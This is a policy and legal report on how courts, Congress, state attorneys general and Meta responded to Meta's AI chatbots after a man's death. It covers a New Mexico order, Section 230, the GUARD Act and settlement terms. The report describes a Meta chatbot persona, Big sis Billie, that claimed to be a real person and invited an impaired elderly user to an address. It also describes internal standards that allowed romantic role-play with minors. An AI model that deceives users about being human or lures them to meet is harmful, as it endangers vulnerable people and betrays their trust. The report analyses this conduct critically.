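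The ban on discussion also seems wider than the judge may have intended. Unlike Meta's autumn 2025 guidelines, the order contains no exception for academic or clinical discussion of abuse. Read literally, it could stop an adult survivor in New Mexico from talking to Meta AI about their abuse. A court would probably interpret it more sensibly, but Meta might prefer to block too much rather than test the order's limits in court.

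Enforcement depends partly on Meta knowing who is a minor, because a teenager whom its systems mistake for an adult could still reach a romantic chatbot. Biedscheid called age verification the key to making the platforms safe for adolescents but concluded that federal children's privacy law prevented him from ordering the stricter checks the state wanted. If Meta believes someone is under 18 but cannot estimate an exact age, it must treat that person as a minor until they prove otherwise.

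Much of this was already Meta's stated policy by August 2026, but the order makes it enforceable. Meta must report to the court on its compliance twice a year, and the state can ask for penalties or further measures if Meta doesn't comply. Biedscheid refused to appoint an independent monitor because the state had been too vague about what the monitor would measure.

The terms would not have helped Wongbandue even if he had lived in New Mexico. They do not restrict a chatbot's romantic role-play with adults, and they do not stop it from claiming to be human or inviting someone to visit.

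### Section 230

Meta argued that Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, barred the public nuisance claim. The court had rejected this defence in May 2024, and Biedscheid rejected it again. The protection applies when a claim treats a company as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Biedscheid concluded that the state was instead suing over the design of Meta's platforms, and that the duty to design a product safely does not come from being a publisher.

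He relied on decisions from other courts because he found no binding precedent close enough to the case. In one, a federal appeals court allowed a suit against Snapchat over a feature that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous behaviour. In another, an appeals court held that TikTok's recommendation of a deadly "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old was the platform's own expression, even though a user had made the video.

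The reasoning in the TikTok case could apply even more strongly to a chatbot, because Meta's software generates the replies. But Biedscheid did not analyse chatbots separately, and users help create most AI characters by customising them. The ruling therefore does not settle how Section 230 applies to a chatbot's replies.

Biedscheid wrote that his decision did not seek to ban specific content, but its chatbot terms ban a specific kind of conversation. He also refused to regulate recommendation algorithms, infinite scroll and autoplay, partly because doing so might violate Section 230 or the constitutional protection of free speech. The most likely justification for treating chatbots differently is that the law protects Meta less when its own software produces the words, but the judge did not say so, and Meta could raise the inconsistency on appeal.

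### Where the order applies and the appeal

The order covers users in New Mexico on Facebook and Instagram. Biedscheid excluded WhatsApp because it does not recommend strangers or content to adolescents. That reason makes sense for protection against predators but has little to do with chatbots, which Meta also offers on WhatsApp. A 15-year-old in Santa Fe could have the same romantic conversation there without Meta breaching the order. It is less clear whether the order covers Messenger, where Big sis Billie operated. The judgment names Messenger as one of Meta's services but does not list it as covered or excluded.

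Meta said it would appeal. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, noted that the company had no deadline to introduce the measures. The five-year period began when the judge issued the order. If Meta posts a bond, a financial guarantee that the state will be paid if the appeal fails, the period pauses during the appeal, so the measures would be postponed but not shortened. Good Morning America reported that Torrez expected the process to take months or years and said his office would press for payment as quickly as possible.

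News coverage up to early December 2026 does not appear to mention a filed appeal or a bond. If Meta has posted a bond, the chatbot terms are probably on hold, and for now New Mexico's teenagers depend on the restrictions Meta chose for itself.

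## How Congress, regulators and Meta responded

The day after Reuters published its investigations, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced a Senate inquiry into Meta. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who helped write Section 230, told Reuters the law should not protect companies' generative AI chatbots. The musician Neil Young stopped using Facebook in protest. Nearly everything lawmakers, regulators and Meta did afterwards concerned children, and very little of it would have helped a confused 76-year-old man.

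### The senators' letters and the hearing

In his letter of 15 August 2025, Hawley gave Meta until 19 September to hand over every version of the content standards, a list of the products they governed, and documents showing who had decided to change them and why. He also ordered the company to preserve relevant messages, including any on personal devices that staff used for work. Hawley presented the inquiry as one about harm to children, but he also asked for safety reviews and incident reports that mentioned romantic role-play or "in-person meetups", which should cover any internal report on Wongbandue's death.

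Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Meta on 8 September, asking for answers by the end of the month and urging it to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether. He had made the same request in September 2023, the month Meta launched Billie, warning that the company was rushing out a product without considering the consequences for young people. He also asked then whether Meta had studied how chatbots affect young users socially and emotionally. According to Markey, Meta ignored that question, so either it had done no such research or it was hiding the results. Meta did answer another of his 2023 questions, confirming that it used teenagers' conversations to train its AI.

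It is unclear what Meta gave either senator. The full content standards have not become public, and neither have the records of who approved the passages on children.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on chatbots on 16 September 2025, three days before his deadline. The best-known testimony concerned other companies. eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* recounts that the parents of a 16-year-old alleged that OpenAI's ChatGPT had coached him into suicide. Megan Garcia made a similar allegation about her 14-year-old son and Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot characters. These cases gave Congress a reason to regulate the whole industry, but they drew its attention further from adults who mistake a chatbot for a person.

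### The GUARD Act

Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025. *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), a statement from Hawley's office, lists three more cosponsors from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026.

The GUARD Act would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors. Senator Josh Hawley's office describes these companions as chatbots that simulate interpersonal relationships or emotional interactions (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The bill would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves or others. It would also require chatbots to tell users of every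 age that they are not human.

Only the last of these would have applied to Wongbandue. Another notice like the one that had scrolled off his screen might have made little difference, but the bill as introduced also required companies to program chatbots not to claim to be human when a user asked. That rule would have applied when Wongbandue asked whether Billie was real, and his daughter Julie believes an honest answer would probably have deterred him. The office's summary of the version that passed committee mentions the duty to disclose but not this rule.

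The bill would require all chatbots to verify users' ages, so adults would have to prove their age too, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that privacy and civil liberties groups have called the bill's language overly broad.

The GUARD Act appears not to have had a vote in the full Senate by early December 2026. Other child safety bills have moved further, but the House and Senate disagree about them. The House passed a bipartisan package in late June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved its own Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*), along with three other bills.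 Some of the four were aimed at chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Hawley will lose the chairmanship he used to open the Meta investigation. Democrats could still revive the bill, since those on the committee also voted for it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

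### Attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies in a letter that they would hold the companies responsible for knowingly harming children. They wrote that Meta had approved, in internal documents, AI assistants that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. Like many press accounts, the letter combined separate provisions on romance and attractiveness. In the published passages, the eight-year-old appears only in the sample on attractiveness.

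The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026) mentions another joint letter from 2025, about chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions. A letter alone cannot compel a company to change its product, but the attorneys general who signed this one were worried about "vulnerable people" as well as children. That phrase fits Wongbandue better than anything in the August letter.

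On 18 August 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation into whether Meta AI Studio and Character.AI had misled people, especially children, by presenting chatbots as mental health tools. The investigation was mainly about marketing, not romantic role-play. A finding against Meta could restrict how it advertises emotional support, but would not necessarily stop its chatbots from inviting users to visit them.

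The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, began its own inquiry on 11 September. It ordered Meta and six other businesses, including Meta's subsidiary Instagram, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how they approved characters, made money from users' attention and told people about risks. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers could support a later case or new rules, but the study put no limits on Meta's chatbots. The commission's questions about approving characters could be useful for adults too, because Meta had approved Big sis Billie.

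### State laws on disclosure

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Companies must tell users clearly that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. They must also have a way to respond when users express suicidal thoughts. California's companion chatbot law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. For users known to be minors, it also requires reminders every three hours and measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

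Both laws came after Wongbandue's death, and a similar law in New Jersey, where he lived, might not have saved him. His chat already had an opening notice and may have been too short to trigger a three-hour reminder. California's test also poorly suits someone with his impairment, because a reasonable person might have understood the "AI" label that he missed. The main weakness of both laws is that they regulate the notice more closely than what the chatbot then tells an adult. A state could argue that a notice is not clear if the chatbot contradicts it a few lines later, but a direct ban on chatbots claiming to be human would be simpler to enforce.

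More states have acted since. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (June 2026) describes their protections for children and teenagers as filling a gap left by Congress. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, found that technology companies were seeking wording in these laws that would exempt some of their key products. A narrow definition of a companion chatbot could cover Meta's AI characters and leave out Meta AI, even though the content standards applied to both.

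### The August 2026 settlement

Meta's largest settlement with the states resolved an older dispute about social media. A coalition of states sued in October 2023, alleging that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by young people, misled the public about the risks and illegally collected data from children under 13. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and the parties settled eight days later. The judge approved the agreement the same day, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026).

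Reports differ on the size of Meta's settlement with the states. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports that New Jersey's attorney general put it at between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion. Meta's own figure was $18 billion, which apparently includes a large award for Texas, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states*. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) describes the Texas agreement as separate. Meta will pay over ten years, and about 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections. New Mexico and Florida are not part of the deal.

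The settlement terms listed by the attorneys general of California and Illinois do not mention chatbots. They include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block on overnight use, stronger age checks and an independent auditor. Some could affect chatbots indirectly. Better age checks, for example, would help Meta identify which users its restrictions on teenagers' chats should cover. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) also lists a commitment to maintain and improve "existing teen content safety measures". Meta applies its content setting for teenagers to conversations with Meta AI, so a state might argue that the commitment covers those conversations, depending on how the judgment defines the measures.

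It is less clear whether the states gave up any claims over chatbots. According to PPC Land, the judgment preserves claims arising from state investigations that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, identified in a letter of 25 August 2026, but the letter is not attached. If it lists a chatbot investigation, claims arising from that investigation survive. Whitford and Miller (2026) reported in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* that Weiser called AI chatbots "a comparable concern" on the day of the settlement. His remark shows that he wanted to look at chatbots next, which gives some reason to think the letter lists such an investigation but does not confirm it.

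The settlement does not bar personal injury suits, so it would not prevent the Wongbandue family from suing. Its protections are for users under 18 and would not have helped Wongbandue himself.

### Who is responsible for a chatbot's words

Any such suit would raise Evelyn Douek's question about how hosting a user's words differs from producing one's own. Section 230 draws a similar distinction. It covers only information that someone else provided, and it counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it.

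On a plain reading of Section 230, Meta provided Big sis Billie's messages. Meta's software composed them for a character that Meta had designed, and neither Wongbandue nor any other user had written the address or the door code. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar in 2023 during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a Supreme Court case about YouTube's recommendations. He said that AI can generate poetry or polemics, and that such content goes beyond what the law protects. The court did not decide the point.

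The best argument for Meta also relies on the text of Section 230, which covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". A language model learns from other people's writing and responds to a user's prompt, so a company can compare it to a search engine that assembles an answer from other people's pages. The comparison is most persuasive when a chatbot summarises an article, or when a user has built the character and steered it toward the harmful reply. The practical argument is that Congress wanted to keep fear of lawsuits from driving platforms to suppress lawful speech, and a company liable for every sentence its chatbots produce might stop them from discussing medicine or law at all.

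The argument against protection is much stronger for Big sis Billie. A summary preserves something from its source, but the chatbot was not summarising anything when it claimed to be waiting in an apartment in New York. If learning from other people's text were enough for protection, almost anything a chatbot wrote would qualify, and the phrase "in whole or in part" would have little effect. A case about a character that a user had built would be harder to decide.

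Even without Section 230 protection, Meta would be liable only if the family proved that it owed Wongbandue a duty of care, that it breached that duty and that the breach caused his death. Causation would be hard to prove because of his fall. Meta could also argue that the chatbot's replies are protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of Garcia's suit against Character.AI and let most of her claims proceed. That ruling does not bind other courts, but it suggests that a family's chatbot case can survive a motion to dismiss.

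### What Meta changed

Meta spokeswoman Stephanie Otway called the new training rules of late August 2025 "interim changes". At the same time, the company limited teenagers to characters focused on education and creativity. According to The Decoder, they could no longer use characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl". Adults could still use them, and the changes did not address chatbots that claimed to be human.

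In October, Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, promised controls for parents in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025). Parents would be able to block individual AI characters, turn off one-on-one chats with all of them, and see the topics their children discussed. This was only part of what Meta's safety staff had wanted in early 2024, because Meta AI would stay on, as Ortutay (2025) noted in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*.

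Earlier that week Meta had also announced content limits for teenagers, based on films suitable for viewers aged 13 and over. Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Ortutay that the announcements were meant to forestall legislation and reassure parents. The film standard is an odd fit for a chatbot, because a film does not involve the viewer in its romance. Meta later said in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) that it trains Meta AI not to have romantic conversations with teenagers.

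On 23 January 2026, before the controls for AI characters had arrived, Meta announced that it would withdraw the characters from teenagers worldwide in the coming weeks. This included people who said they were adults but whom Meta's software had flagged as suspected minors. Mosseri and Wang's updated post described the withdrawal as a temporary pause while the company built a new version. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution noted that Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles the following week over harm to children. The New Mexico trial was also about to start. The timing suggests that Meta wanted to remove an embarrassing product before juries heard about its treatment of children, although it had been under pressure to remove it for months. The withdrawal met part of Markey's 2023 demand, but teenagers kept access to Meta AI.

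Meta said the characters would return with parental controls. They would give age-appropriate answers and keep to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies, according to Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*. They appear not to have returned by early December 2026. Meta decided in August to stop people creating or editing characters, which it explained as a shift toward new products built on Muse Spark, its newer AI model. That decision makes it less clear whether the promised version will come.

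The parental controls that Meta did release were for Meta AI. Since April 2026, parents who supervise a teenager's account have been able to see the topics the teenager discussed with Meta AI over the past week, but not the messages, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026). In July, Meta began alerting these parents if a chat suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, after a staff member had reviewed the chat. Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026) reports that Meta extended supervision to the separate Meta AI app in October.

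Meta has announced nothing similar for relatives of an impaired adult. Even a list of topics might have shown Wongbandue's family that he was talking to a chatbot. But adults have a stronger claim to privacy than children, and many would object to a spouse or a son seeing what they discuss. Letting people choose such an arrangement in advance, perhaps after a stroke or an early diagnosis of dementia, would address some of that objection.

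One measure Meta announced in July does apply to adults. The company is building a way to contact emergency services if a conversation with Meta AI suggests that someone is at imminent risk of suicide. Wongbandue was not suicidal, so his messages would not have triggered it even if it had covered AI characters. But it means Meta is prepared to look for signs of danger in adults' chats. A similar system could look for a user who says he is confused after a stroke, or for a chatbot that has just given someone an address to visit. Chatbot invitations would be easier to prevent, because Meta could block them without judging anyone's mental state.
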